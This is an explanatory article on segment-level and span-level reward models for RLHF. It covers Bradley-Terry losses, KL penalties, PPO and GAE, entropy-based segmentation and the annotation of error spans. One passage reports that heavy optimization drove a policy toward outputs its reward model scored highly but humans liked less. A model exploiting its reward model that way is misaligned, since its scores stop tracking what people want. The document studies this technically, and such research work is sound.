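# Segment-level and span-level reward models in RLHF

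## What a reward for part of a response is, and how RLHF uses it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Usually, people compare complete responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which one they will choose. The reward model then gives each new response a single score. Segment-level and span-level reward models score parts of a response instead. A segment is a run of consecutive tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) that receives one reward, and the segments together cover the whole response. A span is a stretch of text that a person or a program has marked as having some property, usually an error, and much of a response may lie outside any span.

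### The training loop

Most later work starts from the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this recipe as canonical. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

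That last stage is a loop. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A frozen copy of the starting model computes the probabilities of the same tokens, and the gap between its probabilities and the policy's becomes a penalty. An update then raises the probability of tokens that led to better results and lowers the probability of tokens that led to worse ones.

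To turn comparisons into scores, RLHF uses a model of paired choices from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, write the resulting loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(d)\big], \qquad d = r_\phi(x,y^w) - r_\phi(x,y^l)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the answer that people preferred, $y^l$ the one they rejected, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the dataset, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The difference $d$ between the two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first answer: a difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means about 73%, 2 about 88%. Only differences enter the loss, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and the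 zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. (With one score per response this is bookkeeping. It matters more when a response collects many rewards, since a constant added to each of them pays the policy for writing more segments.)

The penalty for drifting from the starting model is known as the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives the full reward as

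$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the responses close to those on which the reward model learned. Without enough of it, training goes wrong in a characteristic way. In the summarization experiments, labelers liked the summaries better under light optimization; under heavier optimization their preference fell, and in the end the reward model's scores ran opposite to human judgement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already reported the same trade, with higher reward at the cost of less natural text. A typical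 value of $\beta$ is small: *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models, which seemed to tolerate a looser leash.

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty splits into one term per token. The reward model's score does not split by itself, and somebody has to decide where it goes. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, give a formula that covers both the usual case and the segment case. For a single reward model it reads

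$$r_t = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j)\, R_\phi(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The response has $L$ segments. Segment $j$ ends at token $T_j$ and receives the score $R_\phi(x,y,j)$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at token $T_j$ and 0 elsewhere. The token at position $t$ is $a_t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt and all tokens before $a_t$. When $L = 1$, this is ordinary RLHF, with a small penalty at every token and one score at the end.

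### From rewards to an update

RLHF mostly uses policy-gradient methods. At each token, these methods take the direction in parameter space that makes the token more probable and multiply it by a number for how well the choice turned out. That number is usually the advantage, which is the expected total reward after choosing this token, $Q(s_t,a_t)$, minus the expected total reward before the token is chosen, $V(s_t)$. The update raises the token's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

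Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so a further network, the value model, learns to predict the reward still to come from any point in the response. Both OpenAI papers start it as a copy of the reward model. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, worked out the standard way to get advantages from its predictions, generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

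$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The term $\delta_t$ is the prediction error at a single token, which is the reward at that token plus the new prediction minus the old one. $T$ is the last token, after which the prediction is zero. The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, though in RLHF it is usually 1, which leaves them unchanged. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count towards the current token's advantage. At $\lambda = 0$ only the token's own error counts, so the estimate is steady but wrong wherever the value model is wrong. The advantage at $\lambda = 1$ is the total (discounted) reward from this token onward minus the prediction, which is right on average however poor the value model is, but very noisy. Practitioners set $\lambda$ between these extremes.

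The advantage then enters proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that wrote this batch of responses. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ changes with every batch, unlike the frozen $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the KL penalty. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a narrow band. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if a token with a positive advantage started at probability 0.10, raising its probability past 0.12 doesn't increase the objective any further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, where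 a random policy scored 0 and the best run scored 1, clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, largely because of one task that went very badly.

Some RLHF algorithms, such as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, don't use a value model. According to the reinforcement-learning chapter of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these methods assign the same advantage to every token of a response, while PPO, which does use a value model, computes a different advantage for each token.

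### One answer at four densities

Density is how often rewards occur within a response. Wu and colleagues illustrate it with a model's answer to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The answer gets the physics right but the conclusion wrong. A shortened version might read, "It takes longer. Water boils at a lower temperature there." In the table, each number in brackets is the reward-model score at the preceding token, excluding the KL penalty.

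| Density | The answer with its rewards |
|---|---|
| Whole response | It takes longer. Water boils at a lower temperature there. (−0.35) |
| Sentence | It takes longer. (−0.5) Water boils at a lower temperature there. (+0.5) |
| Segment | It takes (0) longer. (−0.5) Water boils (+0.1) at a lower temperature there. (+0.4) |
| Token | It (0) takes (0) longer (−0.5) . (0) Water (0) boils (+0.1) at (0) a (0) lower (+0.3) temperature (+0.1) there (0) . (0) |

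The whole-response and sentence scores are illustrative values from a figure by Wu and colleagues, where the first comes from a preference model and the second from a factuality model. The segment and token scores are invented to match. The sentence scores add up to 0, while the whole-response score is −0.35, because the two models judge different things. A denser reward can divide up the original score, or it can come from a different model that learned a different criterion. In the second case, making the reward denser also changes what the policy learns to do.

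### A late reward and a meaningless token

With the whole-response reward, all twelve tokens share one −0.35, which doesn't show that the problem is "longer". This is an old problem in reinforcement learning, called credit assignment. Schulman and colleagues (2015) explain that it gets worse with length because the effect of one action mixes with the effects of all the others, which makes the gradient noisier. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical RLHF response at around 500 tokens and a hard competition-mathematics solution at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Human annotators have a similar problem, and Wu and colleagues cite research on text evaluation in which annotators struggled to compare two long outputs reliably when each had its own mixture of faults.

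The value model is meant to solve this problem. Suppose it predicts a final score of +0.1 before the word "longer" and −0.3 after it. Then $\delta_t = 0 + (-0.3) - 0.1 = -0.4$, which assigns much of the blame to that word even though no reward arrived there. The 2015 paper presents value functions as the remedy for delayed reward in this way. But the value model has to learn these predictions from the same late scores, so the strength of the sparse-reward argument depends on how well it learns them, which is an empirical question.

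Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts without toxic language, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. One version received 1 minus the toxicity of the complete text. The other received, after each sentence, the toxicity before that sentence minus the toxicity after it. These differences sum to a constant minus the toxicity of the complete text, so the total reward is nearly the same in both versions, but it arrives at different times. Over three runs, the highest toxicity among four continuations of a prompt averaged 0.130 with the whole-response reward and 0.081 with the sentence reward, and the fluency measure also improved. The texts had at most 48 tokens, so one might have expected a late reward to do little harm. However, the value model was a smaller GPT-2 than the policy because of limited memory, and a better one might have closed some of the gap.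 The sentence reward also requires more detector calls per example.

Yin and colleagues argue against dividing sentences further into single tokens, because many tokens have no meaning to judge. The tokens of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, include "Brit", "neo" and "redd". Even whether a complete word is right can depend on what follows. In the answer above, "lower" is right because "temperature" follows, and it would be wrong before "altitude". A reward model that reads from left to right has to score "lower" before it reads the next word. As a compromise between sentences and tokens, Yin and colleagues use segments of a few tokens, each beginning where the next token is hard to predict.

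Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also argue in *S2T-RLHF* that people judge answers by claims and sentences, while the label covers the complete response, so deriving token rewards from it assumes too much precision and magnifies its errors. Those errors are considerable, since the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. S2T-RLHF therefore divides the whole-response score among sentences first, and then, within limits, among the tokens of each sentence. The paper claims steadier training with "competitive" preference alignment, which is a weaker claim than saying that people prefer the resulting policy.

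Their objection is strongest against token rewards computed from a whole-response score. It is weaker when an annotator marked the faulty words, because the fine detail then comes from a person. It still applies to some extent, because when Wu and colleagues had two workers mark the same 300 answers, the workers agreed reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained an error but agreed little on exactly where the error began and ended.

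### Three units that papers tend to merge

"Segment-level" and "token-level" can describe the unit of text labeled by people or an automatic metric, the unit that receives a reward, or the unit that the algorithm treats as one action when it computes probability ratios and advantages. These are separate choices, and the main methods make them differently.

| Method | Unit with a label | Unit with a reward | Unit of action |
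|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Whole response | Whole response | Token |
| Wu and colleagues | Span, or whole response for missing information | Sub-sentence, sentence or whole response | Token |
| Yin and colleagues | Whole response | Segment | Segment in the equations, token in the PPO code |
| Chen and colleagues | Whole response | Sentence, then token | Token |

Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. The InstructGPT paper calls its setting a "bandit" environment, a term for problems with a single action and a single reward. The term fits the reward but not the training, which applies a KL penalty at every token and follows the summarization work in treating each token as a time step. Yin and colleagues define the action as a segment, but they split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and use ordinary PPO software, which updates token by token. MA-RLHF, a method that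 Chen and colleagues review, does change the action by grouping tokens into "macro actions".

The distinction determines what an experiment can show. In their question-answering work, Wu and colleagues both replaced preference labels with marked spans and made the reward denser, so either change could explain a gain over ordinary RLHF. The toxicity experiment kept the labels and the action fixed and changed only where the reward was applied. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) isolates a narrower step. Its method and the comparison method compute identical advantages for each of several rewards and differ only in how they distribute those advantages over the tokens. The targeted distribution gained 2.4 and 3.2 points on a test of instruction following, after training with five to thirteen constraint rewards per prompt, and 1.3 and 1.6 points on database queries, with three rewards.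 Under an even spread, adding rewards increases the share of each token's credit that comes from rewards unrelated to it.

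## Choosing where segments begin and end

A segment reward requires a rule for dividing each response into segments before the reward model scores it. The rule has to be automatic because the policy generates thousands of new responses during training, too many for people to divide by hand. It also has to divide them the same way it divided the reward model's training texts, or the reward model will be scoring kinds of segments it wasn't trained on.

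### Sentences and clauses

Splitting text into sentences takes little more than a list of punctuation marks, and a reader can usually judge each sentence. Wu and colleagues score factual accuracy sentence by sentence. For relevance and repetition they use sub-sentences, which also end at commas and semicolons, so a rambling clause can lose reward without lowering the reward for the rest of its sentence.

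Punctuation doesn't always mark a boundary, so a simple splitter will cut "3.8" at the decimal point and "1,000" at the comma. Code is even harder to split by punctuation. *BoundRL* (2025), which divides structured texts such as developers' prompts for language models, works at the token level because code and data formats in these texts don't follow sentence boundaries.

Even in ordinary prose, a clause can depend on the one after it. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong et al., 2024) gives the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect." Cutting at the comma isolates a false statement, so a factuality model may penalize a true sentence. The paper also reports that on general tasks such as article writing, reward models supervised step by step judged less accurately than those supervised on complete responses. Li and colleagues attribute this to low information density,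 which makes it hard to find steps worth judging.

A paper may also use "sentence" for something shorter than a grammatical sentence. The sentence baseline of Yin and colleagues cuts at line breaks, commas, colons and semicolons as well as at the ends of sentences, so most of its pieces are clauses. These pieces may be no longer than the paper's segments, so it is hard to attribute the segment method's higher benchmark scores to segment length alone.

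### Fixed lengths, phrases and claims

A fixed-length rule requires only counting tokens. For example, if a sentence is tokenized as The / brist / le / cone / pine / lives / longest, the three-token chunks are "The bristle", "cone pine lives" and the leftover "longest".

How much the placement of segment boundaries matters depends on where the scores come from. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) score segments without a reward model. The policy completes the text several times from the start of a segment and several times from its end, and the segment's advantage is the change in the share of correct final answers. This works even if a segment ends in the middle of a word, and Guo and colleagues say that their segments don't need to be semantically complete. A fragment such as "cone pine lives" would be harder for a reward model to judge. Their version for long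 mathematical reasoning compares segments of equal length. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it beat GRPO, an algorithm that gives every token of a response the same advantage, by 7 to 11 percentage points. That result is for the complete method, so it doesn't show how good the boundaries were.

Fixed-length chunks have another fault, which also affects scores estimated by sampling. If the chunks are short, the chance of reaching a correct answer may be the same at both ends of a chunk, and the samples used to score it are wasted.

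A syntactic parser, a program that analyses grammar, could split the example into "The bristlecone pine" and "lives longest", which is arguably the best division. But phrases sit inside larger phrases, so someone has to choose the level at which to split. The parser must also suit the language and kind of text, and it may do badly on formulas, code or broken sentences, which a policy can produce during training.

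Separate factual claims would suit a fact-checker even better, but they make awkward segments because the words of a claim often aren't consecutive. For example, in "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes", the claim about her birthplace interrupts the claim about her prizes, and both need her name. A person or, more likely, another language model has to extract the claims and map each one to particular words. Many words will belong to several claims or to none. Claims therefore work better as labels on spans.

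For agents that call tools, the training software already records some boundaries. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) uses an existing mask that has a 1 for each token the policy wrote and a 0 for each token a tool returned. The last run of 1s is the summary, and all earlier runs of 1s together form the tool segment. This rule needs no analysis of the text, but it has only two categories, and a response without tool output counts entirely as summary.

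### The entropy cutoff

Yin and colleagues start a new segment wherever the next token is hard to predict. They measure this with entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $y_{<i}$ is the response before position $i$. The model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen supervised model, the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the KL penalty. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token, and $\log k$ when it considers $k$ tokens equally likely and rules out the rest. The rule then works as follows:

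1. The frozen model reads the prompt and the complete response, and computes a probability distribution for the token at each position.
2. The program computes $H_i$ from each distribution.
3. If $H_i$ is above the entropy cutoff $c_{\text{ent}}$, token $i$ starts a new segment. Otherwise it joins the current one. The first token starts a segment whatever its entropy.

$H_i$ depends only on the text before token $i$, so a common word starts a segment if the model was uncertain about what came next, and a very unexpected word does not if the model was confident.

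Here is the invented sentence again, with invented entropies.

| Token | The | brist | le | cone | pine | lives | longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

| Cutoff | Segments |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | The / bristlecone pine / lives / longest |
| 1.75 | The / bristlecone pine / lives longest |
| 2.25 | The / bristlecone pine lives longest |

The name of the tree stays in one segment at every cutoff because the rest is easy to predict after "brist". This is the method's appeal. But "The" is also a separate segment at every cutoff, even though it is no more a unit of meaning than "brist" is. This probably happens in other sentences too, since the noun after an article is often hard to predict.

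### How long the segments should be

Changing the cutoff covers the full range of densities. Yin and colleagues set it to 0 for their token-level baseline and to 1,000, an entropy no real vocabulary can reach, for their whole-response baseline. They also tried 1.5, 1.75, 2.0 and 2.25 on Phi3-mini Instruct, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. If the entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual in such software, 1.5 is about the uncertainty of an even choice among 4 or 5 tokens, and 2.25 is about that of an even choice among 9 or 10.

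The three higher cutoffs produced average segments of 10 to 22 tokens and much better policies than the cutoff of 1.5. At that length, a 600-token response receives about 27 to 60 rewards. Yin and colleagues equate 10 to 22 tokens with about 3 to 7 words, which looks too low. English usually has about three words for every four tokens, so 8 to 16 words is more likely.

The main experiments used a cutoff of 1.75 for the Phi models and 2.0 for Llama-3-8B. All the ablations were on Phi3-mini, so there is no published sweep for the Llama value. A cutoff probably doesn't carry over from one model to another, because models differ in vocabulary and in how confident training has made their predictions. A more confident model will produce longer segments at the same cutoff.

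Li and colleagues offer a formula for why a middle length might be best. Suppose every token has a true reward $r_t$, but all tokens in segment $S_k$ receive the same score $q_k$. With $K$ segments, the total error is

$$E = K c^2 + \sum_{k}\sum_{t \in S_k} (q_k - r_t)^2$$

The double sum is large when good and bad tokens share a segment. The term $K c^2$ adds a noise variance of $c^2$ for each score, so it grows with the number of segments. We can try the formula on the twelve-token answer about boiling water from the previous section, treating its invented token rewards as the true ones and using each segment's average as $q_k$.

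| Division of the answer | Error from mixing | Total if $c^2 = 0.01$ | Total if $c^2 = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Two sentences | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| "It takes" / "longer" / everything after it | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Twelve tokens | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Token rewards beat sentence rewards when there is little noise, but they are the worst choice in the table when there is more. The division that isolates "longer" is best in both cases, though it has only one more segment than the division into sentences. So where the cuts are made can matter more than how many there are. However, the formula assumes that a score for one token is as noisy as a score for a paragraph, which is doubtful.

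The formula also requires knowing where the bad word is. Li and colleagues use token rewards to find it, starting a new segment wherever the reward jumps from one token to the next. Because these rewards are noisy, the method also uses a Schmitt trigger, a device from electronics with separate thresholds for switching in each direction. This prevents small fluctuations from starting new segments.

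*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that scoring more segments doesn't always help a learner much. The paper analyzes regret, the reward that a learner loses by not following the best policy from the start. More segments reduced regret exponentially when each segment received only a yes-or-no verdict, but made no significant difference when each received the sum of its rewards. The setting has no reward model that reads text, so the result doesn't settle what happens in RLHF, but it is a reason not to assume that more scores must carry more information.

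### What the frozen model costs, and what happens when the policy drifts

Entropy cuts require a forward pass through the frozen model. For reward model training, this means one pass over each preferred and rejected response in the dataset, and the results can be stored. In the PPO stage, entropy cuts could add almost no computation, because the KL penalty already requires the frozen model's probabilities for the same responses. The software only has to compute the entropy before discarding the full distributions.

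Because the model is frozen, the same text always gets the same cuts. But as the policy moves away from its starting point, it produces responses that the frozen model would be unlikely to generate, and the frozen model's uncertainty becomes a poorer guide to their structure. Segments could become shorter or longer. For instance, if the policy falls into repetition, the frozen model can easily predict the text, so repeated sentences might run together into a few long segments. The KL penalty limits the drift, but Yin and colleagues set $\beta$ to only 0.01. They measured segment lengths in the trained policies' responses, so their range of 10 to 22 tokens already includes the effect of any drift, but it doesn't show whether the cuts still fell in sensible places.

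Guo and colleagues instead use the current policy's probabilities, ending a segment after a fixed number of tokens whose probability is below a threshold. The cuts change with the policy, which suits scores that are recomputed by sampling. This would be risky with a trained reward model, because the same response could be cut differently at different points in training. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy more confident, so a fixed threshold would produce fewer and fewer cuts.

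Defining the threshold as a share of tokens would avoid that last problem. In *AdaptiveStep*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) cut at the least probable 2% of tokens, a figure they took from Daniel Kahneman's account of how much human thinking is deliberate. In Yin and colleagues' better runs, about 5% to 10% of tokens started a segment.

### Does uncertainty mark a unit of meaning?

Yin and colleagues describe their segments as semantically complete. That is true only if a language model is less sure of the next token at the start of a unit of meaning than later in it. Their direct evidence is a figure with two responses, one about Buddhism and one about earthquakes, in which the segments look like sensible phrases, but nobody scored the boundaries against ones marked by people.

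*Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) also uses entropy to find boundaries, in this case between words in Chinese, which is written without spaces. A GPT-2 model reads a sentence character by character, and the method puts a word boundary wherever entropy peaks. The assumption that peaks mark boundaries should be safest here, because characters within a word strongly constrain one another, much as "brist" and "lecone" do in "bristlecone". The same signal may not find phrases or arguments.

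*Swordsman* (2026) argues for using phrases as segments in diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of text instead of writing one token after another. It claims that the number of plausible next tokens stays about the same inside a phrase, then jumps from $N_{\text{local}}$ to a much larger $N_{\text{global}}$ at the end, so entropy rises by about $\log(N_{\text{global}}/N_{\text{local}})$. *Swordsman* calls this a proof, but it depends mostly on the premise that phrases keep the choice of next token narrow. Its practical suggestion to cut at local peaks in the rise of entropy, instead of wherever entropy exceeds a global cutoff, is more useful. In the bristlecone sentence, entropy rises by 0.5 before "brist" and by 1.6 before "lives", and cutting at those two peaks gives the same three segments as an entropy cutoff of 1.75.

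*Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) supports a looser connection. It divides texts recursively into chunks of meaning, down to single tokens, and finds that the resulting trees account for much of the text's entropy rate. This result concerns averages, so a text could fit it and still have many uncertain tokens in the middle of a phrase.

*AdaptiveStep* found that in mathematical solutions, a model's confidence tended to be low inside expressions, at the choice of a noun and at the final answer, and was particularly high at line breaks. The line breaks are weaker evidence against Yin and colleagues than they first appear, because a model may confidently predict that a line will end but be uncertain how the next one begins, and the entropy rule would cut at that next token. The uncertain tokens inside expressions are a real difficulty. If a model has low confidence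 in the result of 1 + 1 in the middle of a calculation, a cut there marks a decision even though no unit of meaning has ended.

Liu and colleagues end each step with an uncertain token, so that a reward model can score the policy's choice as soon as the policy has made it. Yin and colleagues start a segment with that token instead. If the three tokens above 1.75 in the bristlecone example ended their segments, the division would be "The / brist / lecone pine lives / longest." These pieces are useless as phrases, but each of the first three ends at a choice.

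Work on reasoning models has also moved away from cutting on entropy alone. *Believe Your Model* (2026), which checks a model's confidence at intervals while it solves a problem, tried cutting wherever entropy exceeded 0.672, about the uncertainty of a coin toss. The steps came out far too short, and the paper had to add a minimum length of 200. This must be partly because the threshold was much lower than Yin and colleagues' 1.75. For its own method, the paper preferred paragraph breaks, which keep a line of reasoning together.

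### Comparisons between rules

The most direct test of the entropy rule would compare its segments with arbitrary cuts of the same average length. Yin and colleagues compared segments with tokens, clauses and whole responses, but not with equal chunks of, say, 15 tokens. Their results therefore don't show how much of the benefit comes from where the cuts fall and how much from segment length.

In mathematical reasoning, *GRPO-VPS* (2026) compared cutting responses at decision points with dividing each response evenly into six segments. The even division did worse, although it produced more segments than cutting at decision points and so gave a denser signal.

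Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, start a segment at each token whose probability is below a threshold $p$. In PPO, they apply GAE's $\lambda$, which shrinks later prediction errors, only when the calculation crosses into a new segment. With $p = 0.2$, their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 40.98 on four sets of competition problems, against 38.89 for the best alternative. On a smaller model, every value of $p$ they tried from 0.05 to 0.9 beat the baselines, so the exact threshold can't matter much.

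Where the cuts fall apparently matters, because uniform segments didn't speed up learning in preliminary tests. Gong and colleagues prove that longer segments tighten an upper bound on the bias of the advantage estimate, but their proof is for uniform segments, the kind that didn't help, so something other than length must explain the gain. Their method also tolerated a huge range of cutoffs, while Yin and colleagues saw a clear drop between 1.75 and 1.5. A reward model has to judge the text inside each segment, whereas Gong and colleagues use segments only to decide where to rely on a value model, which may be less sensitive to the cutoff.

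*AdaptiveStep* reports gains over dividing solutions at fixed symbols, but the reward models it compares also differ in training data and construction. In one test, a reward model chose among the most likely next tokens whenever the policy was unsure. This raised a Mistral-based policy's score on MATH500 from 25.0% to 28.6% with the *AdaptiveStep* reward model, and to 27.6% with Math-Shepherd, an earlier reward model trained on steps that end at a fixed symbol. The test used the reward model only at uncertain tokens, which is where the *AdaptiveStep* model was trained. In a fairer test, each reward model picked the best of several complete solutions, and the Llama-based *AdaptiveStep* model came first in three of four settings.

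Rules that need little compute remain attractive in practice. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) implements cuts at local minima of token probability, but by default it cuts at keywords that typically open a new step of reasoning. Keyword matching is fast, but it works only in languages that have a keyword list.

A model can also learn the boundaries from examples. *BoundRL* trains a language model to generate them, first on annotated texts and then by reinforcement learning, and compares the output with human segments. Models trained instead to label every token tended to produce short fragments, a fault *Believe Your Model* also found with entropy cuts. Learning boundaries from examples doesn't require assuming that uncertainty marks boundaries in meaning, but people must mark segments first. *BoundRL*'s comparison with human segments also doesn't show whether a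 reward model trained on the learned segments would produce a better policy.

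## Training reward models from spans marked by annotators

Once responses are divided into segments, a reward model still needs examples of good and bad segments to learn how to score them. The most direct way to get these examples is to have people read responses and mark what is wrong. Wu and colleagues did this for long answers to factual questions and published their instructions, pay rates and label counts, so new projects can copy or adapt the procedure.

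### The answers and the marks

The QA-Feedback dataset comes from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two right answers because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages, and a good answer uses only facts from them, so annotators can check it without searching the web. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

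Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large, a language model from Google, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. This model, the starting policy, then answered the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked mistakes in one answer to each question. (An appendix gives 2,835 instead of 2,853, so one of the figures probably has two digits swapped.) The reward models therefore learned from this policy's mistakes and may not suit another policy, so the researchers chose not to score ChatGPT's answers with them.

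About 70 people submitted a five-question qualification test, and 15 passed. These workers highlighted the faulty spans in each answer and labeled each span with one of five error types. The paper groups the five types into two categories by whether a worker needs the passages to detect the error, and adds a third category for information missing from the answer.

| Category | What workers marked | Applies to |
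|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | A span |
| Factuality | Text that contradicts the passages or that they don't support | A span |
| Completeness | Passage sentences with information that the answer should have included | The whole response |

Under the instructions, workers were to mark the shortest possible spans, each with one piece of information and one error type. If a span had several faults, irrelevance took priority, so workers didn't check the facts in irrelevant text. This saves time but can hide false statements. Workers labeled 24% of the marked spans as factual errors, but the true share is higher if any of the irrelevant text was also false. They then rewrote the answer with minimal edits to fix everything they had marked.

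Newer guidelines keep much of this. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) asks annotators to mark the parts of an answer that an image doesn't support. Like earlier guidelines, it forbids overlapping spans, and it limits each span to the fewest characters that must change to make the answer correct.

The definition of irrelevance is harder for other projects to reuse. Workers saw a human-written reference answer from ASQA, and background information counted as relevant only if the reference included it. Wu and colleagues showed the reference so that their comparison with models trained on such answers would be fair, and they say the method doesn't need it in practice. A project without reference answers would still have to decide how much background an answer should contain.

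### What the marking cost

Annotators took about 6 minutes to mark and correct one answer and earned $1.65 on average, or $16.50 an hour. At that rate, the 3,353 answers took about 335 hours and cost about $5,500, before platform fees and repeat annotations. Writing a reference answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

Workers took about 6 minutes per question to mark spans, and the same workers took about as long to give ordinary preferences. They marked spans in only one answer per question but compared four answers in six pairs for the preference task, so marking spans took about four times as long per answer.

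*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared how long annotators took with and without marking spans. In both tasks, they read two long answers and chose the better one. In the full task, they also highlighted what they liked and disliked and ticked reasons. The full task took 455 seconds, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone. Most of the time apparently goes into careful reading, which both tasks require.

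### From uncertain edges to segment labels

Two workers marking the same answer seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they gave the same verdict on 83% of sub-sentences for relevance and 92% of sentences for factuality. They agreed 85% of the time on whether a whole answer was complete. These results determined the size of the segments. A sub-sentence or sentence gets the label "has error" if any marked span of the right category overlaps it, and "no error" otherwise.

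For example, the first sentence of the starting policy's answer to the question about Canada correctly gives Borden's term as 1911 to 1920. The second gives Meighen's term as "from 1920 to 1926", although he lost office in 1921 and returned only briefly in 1926. If one worker marks "1926" and another marks "from 1920 to 1926", they disagree about the span, but either mark gives the second sentence the label "has error" and leaves the first with "no error". However, the label no longer shows which part of the second sentence is wrong.

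Raw agreement overstates how consistent the workers were, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Workers called 75% of the answers incomplete. Two workers who did so at random would agree on 62.5% of answers, so 85% agreement covers 60% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, a proportion called kappa. For relevance, where about half of the sub-sentences had an error, kappa is roughly two-thirds. It can't be calculated for factuality from the published counts.

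Using larger units also doesn't resolve disagreement about whether there is an error. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compared the spans marked by two groups of human annotators and counted any overlap as a match, even if the error types differed. The F1 score, which combines the shares of each group's spans that matched the other's, was still only 0.28 to 0.34, so much of the disagreement must be about what to mark as an error.

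Having more than one person annotate each response makes the labels more reliable. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) had three people mark every response and labeled a token as unsupported if at least two of them had marked it. This keeps token-level labels but takes three times the work of using one annotator. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) had annotators judge each sentence instead of marking spans. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Wu and colleagues trained mostly on single annotations, so adding a second annotator may be the most useful change to their procedure, although it would double the annotation work.

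Unmarked text can serve as an example of good text only if annotators looked for every error, as the QA-Feedback workers had to. CH-Wang and colleagues didn't ask for all faults, and their annotators' agreement on exact spans was negligible. The researchers argue that this isn't real disagreement, because an annotator who didn't mark a span might well agree with a colleague who did. That is plausible, but it means that a classifier trained on their data couldn't treat unmarked text as correct.

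### Three reward models

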